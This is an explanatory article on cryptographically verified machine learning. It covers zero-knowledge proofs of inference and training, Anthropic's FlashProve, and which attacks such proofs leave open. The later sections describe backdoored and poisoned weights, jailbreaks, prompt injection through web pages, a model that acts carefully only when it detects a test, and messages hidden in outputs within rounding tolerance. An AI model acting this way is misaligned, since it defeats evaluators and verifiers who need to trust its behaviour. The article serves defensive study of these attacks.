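# Verifiability and adversarial robustness in cryptographically verified machine learning

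## What does a cryptographic proof about a model show, and which attacks does it leave open?

In cryptographically verified machine learning, a model's owner uses cryptographic proofs to show that it ran, trained or tested the model as claimed. Such proofs are needed when one party relies on the outputs of a model that another party holds. For example, a hospital might send data to a company and get a prediction back. The company keeps the model's weights (the numbers that are fixed by training and determine what the model computes) secret because they cost a lot to produce and can leak details of the training data. The hospital therefore cannot rerun the computation, and it has little chance of noticing if the company uses a cheaper model than the one it advertised or invents the answer.

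A zero-knowledge proof deals with this problem by convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company can therefore prove that the prediction came from the advertised model without showing the weights. Researchers often call the use of these proofs in machine learning zkML. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews work from 2017 onwards and sorts it by whether the proof covers training, testing, or inference (running a finished model on a new input).

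Adversarial machine learning, the study of how people make models fail on purpose, offers much weaker guarantees than cryptography. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, points out that no information-theoretic security proofs exist for widely used learning algorithms, and that many defences are supported only by test results. A valid proof about a model gives a customer a very strong guarantee of one statement, but the customer can easily mistake it for a guarantee about the model's behaviour in general.

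### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The prover makes a claim and produces a proof of it, and the verifier checks the proof. In zkML, the prover is usually the company that runs the model, and the verifier is a customer or an auditor.

Before proving anything, the prover publishes a *commitment*, a short value that it computes from the weights and a fresh random number. The commitment must be hiding, so that nobody can learn anything about the weights from it, and binding, so that the prover cannot later pass off different weights as the ones it committed to. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer. An auditor examines and approves the model that decides claims. Later, a customer files a claim and wants to know that the approved model handled it. If the insurer published a commitment at the audit and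 proves every decision against that commitment, the insurer cannot switch models in between.

Each proof concerns a public statement and a private *witness*, the evidence that makes the statement true. In zkML, the witness usually contains the model's weights. Cryptographers ask for three properties. Completeness means an honest prover with a true statement convinces the verifier. Soundness means a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting the verifier to accept a false statement. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

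Soundness often holds only against provers with limited computing power. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) explains that such a proof is strictly called an "argument", but it uses "proof" for both, as does most of the literature.

Proofs about models also need a stronger property, *knowledge soundness*, which requires the prover to possess the witness. Balan and colleagues give an example from hashing. SHA-256 produces 256-bit outputs, so at least two 257-bit inputs must share an output, and anyone can prove that such a pair exists without being able to name one. Proving only that weights exist would be just as useless for a neural network, since for almost any output, some weights would produce it. The verifier wants to know that the prover holds the weights behind the commitment and that those weights produced this output.

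### How a network becomes equations

Proof systems of this kind check polynomial equations over a prime field, the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some large prime p, with addition and multiplication that wrap around at p. A compiler must first translate the network into such equations. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how two compilers, ezkl and zkml, do this. Each takes a trained network and produces a set of equations, or constraints, for every layer. Together, the constraints form the *circuit*.

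A prime field has no floating-point numbers, so the compiler quantises each real number x to the integer ⌊x · 2^s⌋, where s sets the precision. The rounding makes the computation differ slightly from the original network's, and an attacker may be able to exploit the difference. Matrix multiplications and convolutions consist of additions and multiplications, so they translate directly into field operations.

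Other operations take more work. Multiplying two scaled integers also multiplies their scales, so the circuit has to divide the result to restore the original scale, but a prime field has no integer division. The prover instead supplies a quotient q and a remainder r for the value v, and the circuit checks that v = qB + r and that r lies between 0 and B − 1. Activation functions such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, are not polynomials. The compiler therefore tabulates every input-output pair in the quantised range, and the prover shows that its pair occurs in the table. Such lookups are awkward in the older circuit format, R1CS, in which every constraint sets the product of two linear expressions equal to a third. The newer PLONKish formats have lookups built in, which is why ezkl and zkml use them.

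The circuit must constrain each of these steps. Xue and colleagues stress that a single unconstrained operation lets a malicious prover fill in any value it chooses, and the verifier, who sees only the proof, cannot detect this.

A small example is a linear classifier with weights (2, −1), which computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and answers "accept" when the score is positive. On the input (1, 1) the score is 1, so it accepts. The circuit needs an equation for the score and a range check for the decision. The range check is needed because −1 and p − 1 are the same element in a prime field of size p. Without a check that confines the score to a small interval around zero, a prover could present a slightly negative score as an enormous positive one.

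How can a verifier check the score without seeing the weights? Many zkML systems use the *sumcheck protocol*, which Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, set out in detail. For the small classifier it needs one round:

1. The prover encodes the weights as a polynomial W(z) = 2 − 3z, so that W(0) = 2 and W(1) = −1, and commits to W. The input (1, 1) becomes the polynomial X(z) = 1, which the verifier can compute alone. The score is W(0)X(0) + W(1)X(1).
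2. The prover claims that the score is 1 and sends the product q(z) = W(z)X(z) = 2 − 3z. The verifier checks that q(0) + q(1) = 2 − 1 = 1.
3. The verifier picks a random number r from the field. The prover opens the commitment at that one point, proving what W(r) is, and the verifier checks that W(r)X(r) = q(r).

If the prover had claimed a score of 3, it would have needed a different polynomial in step 2, such as 3 − 3z, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The protocol is sound because two different polynomials of degree two or less agree in at most two points, so the false one passes step 3 with probability at most 2/p, and p is huge. The exchange as written is not zero-knowledge, since q reveals the weights. Real systems prevent this by masking the polynomials with random values. For a layer with many values, the two parties repeat the round once for each variable of a larger polynomial,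 then move to the next layer, working back from the output to the input.

Checking such a proof usually takes little computation, but producing one takes a lot. Xue and colleagues worked with circuits of up to 25.3 million constraints and cite benchmarks in which proving takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as plain inference. Sanjaya and colleagues measured a smaller overhead when they ran zkGPT, an existing system, on the 2019 language model GPT-2. Proving a response of 64 tokens (word fragments) took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long as the 94.55 milliseconds the same 192-core machine took to generate it. Their own method splits the proof into parts that run in parallel and is up to 6.84 times faster than zkGPT. Even so, most experiments in this field involve models far smaller than the commercial ones of 2026.

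### Three statements

Nearly everything that people prove about models takes one of three forms.

A *proof of inference* shows that a model f with committed weights w produces the output y from the input x, or y = f_w(x). The verifier knows x, y and the commitment to w, and in most systems the architecture f as well. Each new input needs a new proof.

A *proof of training* shows that **w = Train(D, seed) for committed D**, meaning that the committed weights w came from running a stated procedure on a committed dataset D. The seed fixes the random choices made in training, such as the order in which the procedure visits the examples, because otherwise the same data could lead to many different models. *ZKBoost* (2026) gives a typical definition for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. It requires that any prover with a valid proof know a dataset and a model that the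 training algorithm derived from it, and that the proof reveal nothing about either beyond the commitments.

**Property P holds of w.** The property may be accuracy on a test set, equal treatment of two groups, or local robustness, which means that every input within a stated distance of a given input receives the same prediction. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) proves local robustness for hidden weights. The property can also be a score. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves the value of a large language model's training objective on a public set of texts. Soundness there means that a trainer gets caught if they overstate the score, or if they compute it with weights other than the committed ones or with a different architecture or objective from those declared. The paper has "proof of training" in its title, but it belongs here because its guarantee concerns what the finished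 weights achieve.

The exact wording of P matters a great deal. A proof that "this model is 99% accurate on these thousand records" establishes the model's accuracy only on those records. Luck and colleagues built a model with provable accuracy above 99% on the audit data, but it scored below 30% on fresh data from the same distribution. The cryptography worked as designed, but the auditors had asked for a proof about the audit data when they needed one about new data.

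The three statements can support each other if they refer to the same commitments. A proof of training ties the weights to a dataset, a proof of some property shows that those weights passed a test, and a proof of inference ties an answer to those weights. Without shared commitments, a provider could prove a property of one model and serve another. In 2025, Balan and colleagues knew of no system that had linked all the stages of a model's life in this way.

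### The attacks and the people behind them

An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make the model give a wrong output. In well-known cases, image classifiers classified altered stop signs as speed limit signs. The attacker acts after training and changes only the input.

In a *data poisoning* attack, the attacker tampers with training data to make the trained model worse in general or to get particular predictions wrong. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that a model shows only on inputs satisfying a condition known to the attacker, called the trigger. In an example from Vassilev and colleagues, the trigger is a square of white pixels, and an image that contains it gets the label the attacker wants. Ordinary tests are likely to miss a backdoor because a good trigger rarely occurs in ordinary data. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training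 data, or by changing the training code or the weights.

Four kinds of people might do these things. The provider runs the model and answers queries. The trainer produces the weights, often within the same company as the provider, though some firms outsource training. A data contributor supplies some of the training records, perhaps without the trainer's knowledge, by posting text or images on a website that the trainer later scrapes. A user supplies the input. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign also counts as a user here.

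Luck and colleagues explain how the threat in a cryptographic audit differs from the one studied in research on poisoning. In poisoning research, the model provider is the victim. It wants an accurate model, but an outsider corrupts part of its data, and it can inspect both the data and the model for signs of trouble. In a cryptographic audit, the provider is the suspected attacker. It can corrupt all the data, or skip training and write the weights by hand, and it can ignore any instruction to run a defence against poisoning. The auditor has to defend against these attacks without being allowed to inspect the data or the model.

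The table pairs each of the four adversaries with each of the three statements. Its entries apply when the proof system is sound and all the proofs refer to the same commitments.

| Adversary | y = f_w(x) | w = Train(D, seed) | Property P holds of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Cannot swap the model or invent an output. Can commit to a bad model. | Cannot serve weights that the stated procedure did not produce. | Cannot serve a model that lacks P. Free in everything P leaves out. |
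| Trainer | No constraint. The weights may contain a backdoor. | Cannot edit the weights by hand or depart from the procedure. Can choose bad data. | Must deliver weights that have P, however it arrived at them. |
| Data contributor | No constraint. | Cannot change records after the commitment. Can poison them before. | Constrained only if P excludes the effect of the poison. |
| User | No constraint. Any input gets a valid proof. | No constraint. | Constrained only if P covers the altered input. |

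The weak cells are all weak because soundness catches only people who misreport a computation. Someone who contributes a poisoned record or submits a doctored image doesn't do that. The trainer really did train on the poisoned record and the model did misread the image, so the corresponding statements are true and an honest prover can prove them.

Separately, bugs in the proof system can invalidate even the strong cells. The compiler's documentation page, ezkl's *Security*, lists data poisoning among the attacks on the model, but treats circuits with missing constraints, which let the verifier accept a bad proof, as a fault in the proof. It also warns that nobody has audited ezkl, and that zkML is only one component of a larger system that needs careful thought as a whole.

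### A valid proof of a flipped decision

The classifier with weights (2, −1) accepts the input (1, 1) with a score of 1. An attacker who wants a rejection lowers the coordinate with the positive weight and raises the other. Moving each by 0.4 gives (0.6, 1.4), which scores 2 × 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.2, so the classifier rejects it.

The provider proves this second inference the same way as the first. It multiplies the input by ten to get whole numbers, so the input polynomial is X(z) = 6 + 8z. The weight polynomial is still 2 − 3z, and the product is q(z) = 12 − 2z − 24z². Its values at 0 and 1 are 12 and −14, which add up to −2, or −0.2 after dividing by ten. The opening at a random point also matches. The verifier correctly accepts the proof, because the committed model does give −0.2 on that input. The proof for (0.6, 1.4) is as valid as the proof for (1, 1), and nothing in it marks the input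 as manipulated.

One form of the problem is that proofs certify computation, and they cover good behaviour only if someone writes it into the statement being proved. That is easy for this classifier. A change of at most ε in each coordinate moves the score by at most 2ε + ε = 3ε, so no change smaller than one third per coordinate can flip the decision at (1, 1). A provider could prove the corresponding property for ε = 0.3 and keep the weights hidden. For ε = 0.4 the property is false, and soundness protects the customer by preventing any provider from getting the verifier to accept a false robustness claim. It is much less clear whether such proofs are feasible for a large network and for properties that people care about.

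Secrecy causes the other form of the problem. The calculation with 3ε took one line because the weights were visible, and somebody who holds only a commitment cannot do it. With a real network, the same secrecy hinders a defender who wants to search the weights for a backdoor or the training data for poisoned records. Model owners also have noncommercial reasons for secrecy. Zhong and colleagues mention that exposed weights can leak training data and make possible *white-box attacks*, in which the attacker knows the model's internals. A *black-box* attacker has only the model's inputs and outputs. Hiding the model therefore hinders both attackers and defenders, and there is no general reason to expect that it hinders attackers more.

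Luck and colleagues note that a proof about a model with public weights can drop the zero-knowledge property and still be short, quick to check and sound. Defenders can then inspect whatever they like, but the input (0.6, 1.4) still flips the model's decision.

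## Does a proof of inference help when the input or the model is malicious?

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published FlashProve, a program that proves that a particular language model wrote a particular reply. The team tested it on a model with 400 billion parameters, so it is a more realistic example of a proof of inference than a classifier with two weights. FlashProve can expose a provider who secretly serves a different model, but it doesn't protect against a prompt that manipulates the right model, or against a model that was already bad when the provider committed to it.

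### From commitment to verification

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights Meta lets people download. Maverick is a *mixture of experts*, a network with many parallel parts, only a few of which process any one token. The prover only has to handle the roughly 17 billion parameters that are active for each token.

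A proved reply takes four steps:

1. The provider commits to the weights. This takes about 39 minutes and produces a commitment of 6.5 MB, which is small beside the roughly 200 GB that 400 billion weights occupy at four bits each. The provider has to repeat the step after about 16 million requests.
2. A client sends a prompt, and the provider's model answers it.
3. The provider runs the prover on the prompt and the reply. One H100 (an Nvidia data-centre GPU) with 24 CPU cores gets through about 110 tokens a second, so a request of 1,024 tokens takes a little over nine seconds. The proof is about 19 MB, thousands of times larger than the text it concerns.
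4. The client checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply. This takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one, and needs no GPU.

FlashProve assumes *deterministic decoding*, in which the model always continues with the token that it scores highest. For a prompt x and a reply y₁, …, yₙ, the claim at position t is then

y_t = argmax_v s_w(v | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}),

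where s_w(v | …) is the score that the committed weights w give to the token v after all the text so far. The verifier knows x and the reply, and the weights stay private.

The main benchmark checked one generated token per request, but Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that checking every token made no measurable difference to the speed. This is probably because the prover does not have to generate the reply again token by token. Once the whole reply exists, a language model can compute the scores at every position in one pass, as it does when it reads a prompt. Checking every token matters to the client because a proof covers only the positions it checks, so someone could rewrite an unchecked sentence and the proof would still pass.

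FlashProve has two verifiers: a fast one in C++ for daily use and another in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The team proved that the Lean verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but the C++ one has no formal guarantee. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so somebody still has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code. The prover has no formal checks. This matters less for soundness, since a faulty prover cannot make a sound verifier accept a false statement, but it could still leak the weights.

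### What the proofs cost

Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running Maverick on eight H100s with vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load Anthropic tested. Ticong points out that this comparison counts only prompt processing. Generating a reply token by token uses a GPU less efficiently than reading a prompt, so the multiple would probably be lower if the comparison included both. It would still be far too high for a provider to prove every reply. Proving one request in a hundred would add roughly 70 to 95% to the GPU time for prompt processing, though checking only some requests has its own weaknesses.

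Even so, FlashProve is a big improvement. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) takes two comparisons from Anthropic's technical report. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, or about 51 seconds per token. FlashProve takes less than a hundredth of a second per token, which makes it more than 5,000 times as fast, ignoring any difference in hardware. The company Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens a second on a different model but has not published its code.

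Proving times for different models are easier to compare when divided by the number of parameters and tokens. *Sable* (2026), which presents a competing prover, reports this figure in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The 2024 system zkLLM takes 30.2 picoseconds per parameter per token, and Sable's prover takes 0.48 to 0.75 on a model with 32 billion parameters. FlashProve takes 0.56, counting only active parameters. The machines differ, and *Sable* attributes part of its lead over zkLLM to a faster GPU. FlashProve's figure includes zero knowledge and Sable's does not, which suggests that hiding the weights is not what makes these proofs slow.

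### Why a commercial service could not simply switch it on

FlashProve works only for mixture-of-experts models and handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, much less than an ordinary conversation. It hides the weights but not the architecture. Anthropic warns that the time it takes to generate a proof could leak information about the weights, a risk this version does not address. Ticong reports that the repository describes the program as an unmaintained research artefact, and that Anthropic has announced no plan to build it into Claude.

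The difference in arithmetic is a more awkward limit. Commercial models run in floating point and usually pick each token partly at random, while FlashProve proves an integer-only version of the model with deterministic decoding. The researchers used the integer model to score 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference, without producing full proofs. None matched the integer model's top choice at every position.

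The integer and floating-point versions of a model can behave almost alike and still fail an exact comparison nearly every time. Suppose they agreed on 99% of tokens, independently at each position. A 500-token reply would then match throughout with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. An honest provider who serves the floating-point version would therefore usually fail the comparison, so a mismatch is no evidence of fraud. The provider can avoid this problem by serving the integer version. Alternatively, the verifier can tolerate some departures from the top-scoring token, and FlashProve has a scoring policy for this. Acceptance then depends on how much the policy allows, and it no longer establishes how the provider generated the text.

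*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a more ambitious solution. Despite its name, the preprint is by an independent researcher who does not work on Anthropic's project. Song's system runs the floating-point model unchanged, records intermediate values, and later proves that a random sample of the computation was correct to within rounding error. Song also points out that if a provider using the integer approach sometimes cannot produce a proof because the two versions disagree, each failure reveals something about the hidden values inside the network. The reported results are still far from commercial use. Proving a reply from a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 103 times as long as generating it, and Song too resorts to proving 1% of replies to limit the computation.

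### The cheating that a proof prevents

Song lists common ways for providers to save money at the customer's expense: running a smaller or older model when the servers are busy, lowering the precision of the weights, skipping layers, shortening the context, using a cheaper hidden prompt, or returning a stored answer to a similar question. A customer will rarely notice from the text. Statistical tests can compare a service's replies with samples from the genuine model, but Song cites evidence that these tests fail when the provider substitutes the model in 20% of requests or fewer.

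A proof of inference works on a single reply. If a smaller model wrote the reply, at least one token will almost certainly differ from the committed model's top choice, and the provider cannot prove that it matches. A provider could draft the reply with a small model and check it with the large one, and the proof would be valid if every token matched. This would be harmless, because the customer would get exactly the text that the large model would have written.

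But the weights only partly determine a reply. Commercial services usually place a hidden system prompt before the customer's message, and many models write hidden reasoning before they answer. Song notes that FlashProve and earlier full proof systems model neither. A provider using FlashProve would have to show the verifier all the text that went into the model. Song's design includes the system prompt in the commitment, and in tests the verifier rejected a reply whose system prompt had been changed.

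A valid proof for the right architecture may not mean that the provider did the work of a large model. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong and Liu, 2026) shows that a dishonest provider can pass verification with only about as much computation as a much smaller model requires.

The same check protects an honest provider from intruders. Someone who breaks into an inference server might insert a false sentence into a reply, or a malicious line into code the model has written. The intruder could not produce a valid proof for the altered text, because it is not the committed model's output. At most, the intruder could suppress the proof, and clients who expect one would notice that it was missing.

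Anthropic seems to care about this use at least as much as about convincing customers, and it is also pursuing methods that need less computation. The 19 October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes a separate prototype that runs on the company's production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began to sign all its internal token traffic, which has so far caught one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic now prefers the term "inference verification" because "provable inference" suggests a narrower approach than it thinks necessary. A signature takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but outsiders who rely on it have to trust the company that signed.

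A company could also give outside evaluators a cautious model to test and then sell access to a different one. If the evaluators demand proofs and publish the commitment they tested against, customers can check later replies against it. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a workshop about verification, describes proving which version of a model is running as technically tractable and commercially useful. Such a proof would let users check whether the evaluation results still apply or the company has since modified the model. Regulators could use the same method to check that a company serves only models they have approved, a use Anthropic suggests.

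All of this depends on where the commitment came from. Ticong notes that customers need to get it from somebody they trust to identify the model. If the suspected provider supplies it, a valid proof shows only that the provider used the model it chose to commit to. In Anthropic's own test, the weights came from a four-bit version of Maverick that a third party had compressed and published. A proof against that commitment shows that this version produced the reply, but the customer still has to decide whether this version is what they meant by "Llama 4 Maverick".

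### The attacks that go straight through

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose an attacker finds a prompt x* that makes the committed model write y*, a set of instructions for a weapon. The provider can prove that the model replied to x* with y* because it did, just as the provider could prove the small classifier's flipped decision.

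Much of the defence against jailbreaks also lies outside the model. In Anthropic's roadmap, the safeguards for its most powerful models include classifiers at least as robust as its original Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content. A proof about the main model does not show that those classifiers were switched on. The provider could commit to each classifier and prove its output too. Song leaves external classifiers out of the first version but suggests adding them this way. The customer would then know that the classifier ran, but a jailbreak that fools it would still get a valid proof.

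A proof of inference can reveal an adversarial change to an input only if the change is made after the customer sends it. If someone alters a hospital's scan on its way to the provider, the proof will concern the altered scan, and the hospital will see that it does not match the one it sent. If someone alters the scan before the hospital sends it, or puts stickers on a road sign before a camera photographs it, the input in the proof will be the one the customer supplied, so comparing the two will not reveal the change.

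Language models that use tools are exposed in both ways at once. An attacker can plant instructions on a web page, and these become part of the model's input when it reads the page. Song explicitly excludes the truth of outside tool results from the guarantee. Proving that the page's operator really served the text would not help if the operator is the attacker.

A provider can commit to backdoored weights as easily as to clean ones, and because the commitment is hiding, nobody can tell from the commitment which it contains. Every later proof will be valid, including the proof for an input that contains the trigger. The binding property even helps the attacker, because it guarantees that customers keep getting the backdoored model.

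This also weakens the protection for evaluators. Proofs stop a company from testing one model and serving another, but the company could still train a single network to be careful when a conversation looks like a test and careless otherwise. The evaluators and the public would then check their replies against the same commitment, and all the proofs would pass. Carmakers have cheated on emissions tests in a similar way, using software that recognised the test.

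Proofs of inference have some value after an attack. If a harmful reply has a valid proof, the provider cannot blame an intruder or claim that somebody forged the conversation. Investigators know which weights to study, and they can reproduce the reply exactly if decoding is deterministic and the provider gives them access. The proof does not prevent the harm, but it may give the provider a stronger reason to fix the model.

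### Can a proved benchmark score stand in for robustness?

Many proofs together might show whether a model is good, even though a single proof cannot. Customers usually have to trust a developer's benchmark results because they cannot rerun the benchmark on a private model. *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2024) proposes an alternative called *verifiable evaluation*. The developer runs the committed model on a public test set, proves the outputs with zkSNARKs (zero-knowledge proofs that are short and quick to check), and packages the proofs with the resulting score. Anyone can then confirm that some fixed, hidden weights achieved the stated accuracy or fairness result. If the developer later proves its everyday answers against the same commitment, customers know that those answers come from the model that earned the score.

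With a proof of inference, a developer can no longer invent a result, or test a large model and sell a small one under its score. But how useful the score is to a customer depends on how the test set was chosen. If the developer knew the questions before committing to the model, it could have fitted the weights to them, as Luck and colleagues did to pass an audit.

The obvious fix is to draw the test items at random *after* the commitment, so that the score supports a statistical conclusion about new data. The probability that the measured accuracy on n random items exceeds the true accuracy by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²), by Hoeffding's inequality. With 10,000 items and t = 0.019, this is less than one in a thousand, so a model that scores 99% is very unlikely to have a true accuracy below 97.1%. Together with the proofs, this is about the strongest evidence of average performance available.

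Robustness is about something else. An attacker does not draw inputs at random, and a model can have perfect accuracy on average inputs while every one of them sits next to an input that it gets wrong. The classifier that scores 2x₁ − x₂ and accepts when the score is positive is enough to show this. Take a test set of four inputs, of which the classifier should accept the first two and reject the others:

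| Input | Score | Correct? | Can an attacker flip it with changes of 0.1? | With changes of 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| (1, 1.5) | 0.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| (0.5, 1.5) | −0.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| (0.4, 1.2) | −0.4 | Yes | No | Yes |

By the earlier bound of 3ε, the score can move by up to 0.3 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. The provider can prove 100% accuracy on this test set. The classifier keeps all of that accuracy under the smaller changes but none under the larger ones. Because the proved accuracy is the same either way, the customer can't use it to tell which attack to worry about.

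Adding random noise to test cases is a poor way to catch the problem when each case has many input values. Consider a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and a case that it scores at 1. Moving every input up or down by 0.1 at random shifts the score by only about 0.1 on average, because most of the changes cancel out. The chance that such noise turns the score negative and flips the decision is less than one in 10²¹, so no realistic number of random tests would find the problem. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can move every input in the harmful direction, so that the changes add up. Changes of slightly more than 0.01, about a tenth the size of the random noise, are then enough to flip the decision.

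Backdoors escape detection for a simpler reason. If the trigger occurs in one ordinary input in a million, a random test set of 10,000 items has about a 99% chance of not containing it. Even if it appeared once, the score would drop by only 0.01 percentage points.

A better benchmark helps somewhat. Evaluators could collect known jailbreaks or adversarial examples and ask for a proved score on them. A poor score would be useful, but a good one is harder to interpret because it shows only that the committed model resists those particular attacks. Attackers adjust their attempts based on the model's replies, while a benchmark is fixed. Evaluators can imitate attackers by searching for new attacks on the committed model, using proofs of inference to confirm that they are testing the right one. The search may still miss an attack that someone finds later.

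Testing every altered version of an input is not feasible either. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If an attacker may raise each number by one step, lower it by one step or leave it alone, the image can have up to 3³⁰⁷² versions, a number with 1,466 digits. No prover could be fast enough to prove inference on each one separately. The bound of 3ε covers all the versions of an input at once, but it comes from an argument about the weights, not from running the model.

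## Can an attacker exploit differences between the proved computation and the real one?

The bound of 3ε holds for exact arithmetic. Most deployed models use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the computer rounds after almost every operation and the computed score differs slightly from the exact one. Proof systems work with integers and round differently. A provider can therefore hold a valid proof about one computation while customers receive the results of another, and an attacker can look for inputs on which the two disagree. Attackers have a similar opportunity when verifiers accept approximate matches or check only part of a computation to save time. Sometimes the proof system itself has a flaw, and the verifier accepts a proof of a false statement.

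### When rounding breaks a robustness guarantee

The small classifier gives the input (α, α) a score of 2α − α = α. Changes of up to 0.3 per coordinate lower the score by at most 0.9, so the classifier is robust at this input whenever α is above 0.9. At α = 0.9000001, the worst permitted change leaves a score of only 10⁻⁷. If the software's rounding errors can reach 10⁻⁶, the computed score may fall below zero, in which case the robustness claim fails for the software even though it is true in exact arithmetic.

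Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can make real image classifiers fail where they were proved robust. They used MIPVerify, a program that either proves a network robust at an input or finds a counterexample. It searches for the permitted change that minimizes the correct class's score minus the highest competing score, and it declares the network robust if that difference is still positive. Jia and Rinard adjusted the brightness of ordinary images until MIPVerify could only just prove the network robust. Close to these images, they found others that the network misclassified, although MIPVerify had ruled out such failures. They tested five ways of computing the same network layer on CPUs and GPUs, and had to search for failures separately for each because the rounding errors differed.

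Better training cannot remove these borderline inputs. If an input changes gradually from one that the network classifies robustly to one that it misclassifies, the worst-case gap passes continuously from positive to negative. At some point the gap is positive but smaller than the rounding error, however small that error is.

For a fixed, honestly trained network, the damage is probably limited, because the attacker has to start from an image that sits almost exactly on the edge of the guarantee. An attacker with that much choice of starting image could usually pick one with no guarantee at all. The danger is greater when the attacker supplies the network. Jia and Rinard also constructed architectures and weights that made another verifier, CROWN, give wrong results. A company that accepts outside models because they pass a robustness check could let in a model that isn't robust. If the weights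 were hidden and the company saw only a proof that the check had passed, it couldn't inspect them for anything odd.

Jia and Rinard want verifiers to calculate how large the rounding error can get and allow for it, rather than rely on ad hoc patches. With an error of at most 10⁻⁶, a verifier that did this would certify the small classifier at (α, α) only for α above 0.900001. Some certification methods already track such bounds, but in 2020 nobody had established how well they would work for the faster, less accurate ways of computing convolutions.

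The other fix is to verify, prove and serve the same integer network. Commercial services would then have to give up floating-point inference, whose replies never fully matched the integer version's in Anthropic's test of FlashProve.

### Models that change when somebody rounds them

Serving the integer version is safe only if that is the version people tested. Suppose the small classifier has a third input t, which reaches the score along two paths with weights 0.9 and −0.9:

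score = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.9t − 0.9t.

The two paths cancel, so t has no effect and no test of the floating-point model will find one. Suppose the provider then rounds every weight down to a whole number. The weight 0.9 becomes 0, −0.9 becomes −1, and the score becomes 2x₁ − x₂ − t. At (1, 1) with t = 3, the score drops from 1 to −2 and the decision flips. A proof that the provider rounded the weights correctly would not help, because correct rounding activates the backdoor.

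Real systems keep more digits than this, but a large network also has more weights to spread the change across. In a layer with 10,000 inputs, all equal to 1, and weights rounded to the nearest 1/256, rounding changes each weight by at most 1/512. With ordinary weights, the errors mostly cancel, and their sum is typically around 0.1. If someone has chosen the weights so that every error has the same sign, the sum can reach 19.5.

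In 2024, Egashira and colleagues built language models that behaved normally at full precision but produced insecure code, among other things, after a user quantised them with common methods. The defence is to quantise the model first, commit to the quantised version, and run every evaluation on that version.

A similar gap arises when a proof system has to approximate a function. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that proves a language model's inference one layer at a time and replaces functions such as exponentials with lookup tables. In tests on ordinary text, the tables changed the model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts the next token, by less than 0.01%. But this is an average, and an attacker can look for unusual inputs where the error is larger.

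An attacker might be able to exploit the attention mechanism, which weights each earlier token in proportion to e^z, where z is that token's score minus the highest score. Wang's table stops at z = −8 and treats anything lower as −8. An irrelevant token at z = −30 should get practically no weight, but the table gives it e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003, times the top token's weight. If 255 such tokens accompany one relevant token, together they take about 8% of the attention. If the same table were used for a context of 3,000 tokens, they could take half. Whether anyone can use this to produce a harmful reply is unclear, but the perplexity figures don't rule it out. Here too, the safest course is to test and serve the approximated model.

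### How much deviation does a tolerance hide?

A verifier who has the weights can skip the zero-knowledge proof and run the model again. But an honest provider's floating-point results may not match the rerun exactly, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. In single precision, 10⁸ + 1 rounds to 10⁸, so (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. GPUs add up millions of numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests the machine handles at once. Verifiers therefore usually accept results within a small margin, which also gives a dishonest provider room to change the results within that margin.

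Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, mainly considers a government or company that has agreed to restrict its AI work and will cheat if it expects to get away with it. It might run unreported requests alongside the declared ones, or hide messages in the model's outputs. It could hide messages by using positions where the two best tokens are so close that rounding could explain either choice. If 1% of positions are like this, it can encode one bit in each, which gives ten bits in a 1,000-token reply and more than a megabyte in a million replies, while each reply looks normal. Statistical checks can limit this hidden channel but cannot close it.

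An attacker can have a lot of room to tamper if the verifier doesn't know the provider's set-up. When Cankaya compared two versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for GPU computing, the model's internal values differed by 1 to 5%. A verifier who had to tolerate differences that large could miss a good deal of tampering.

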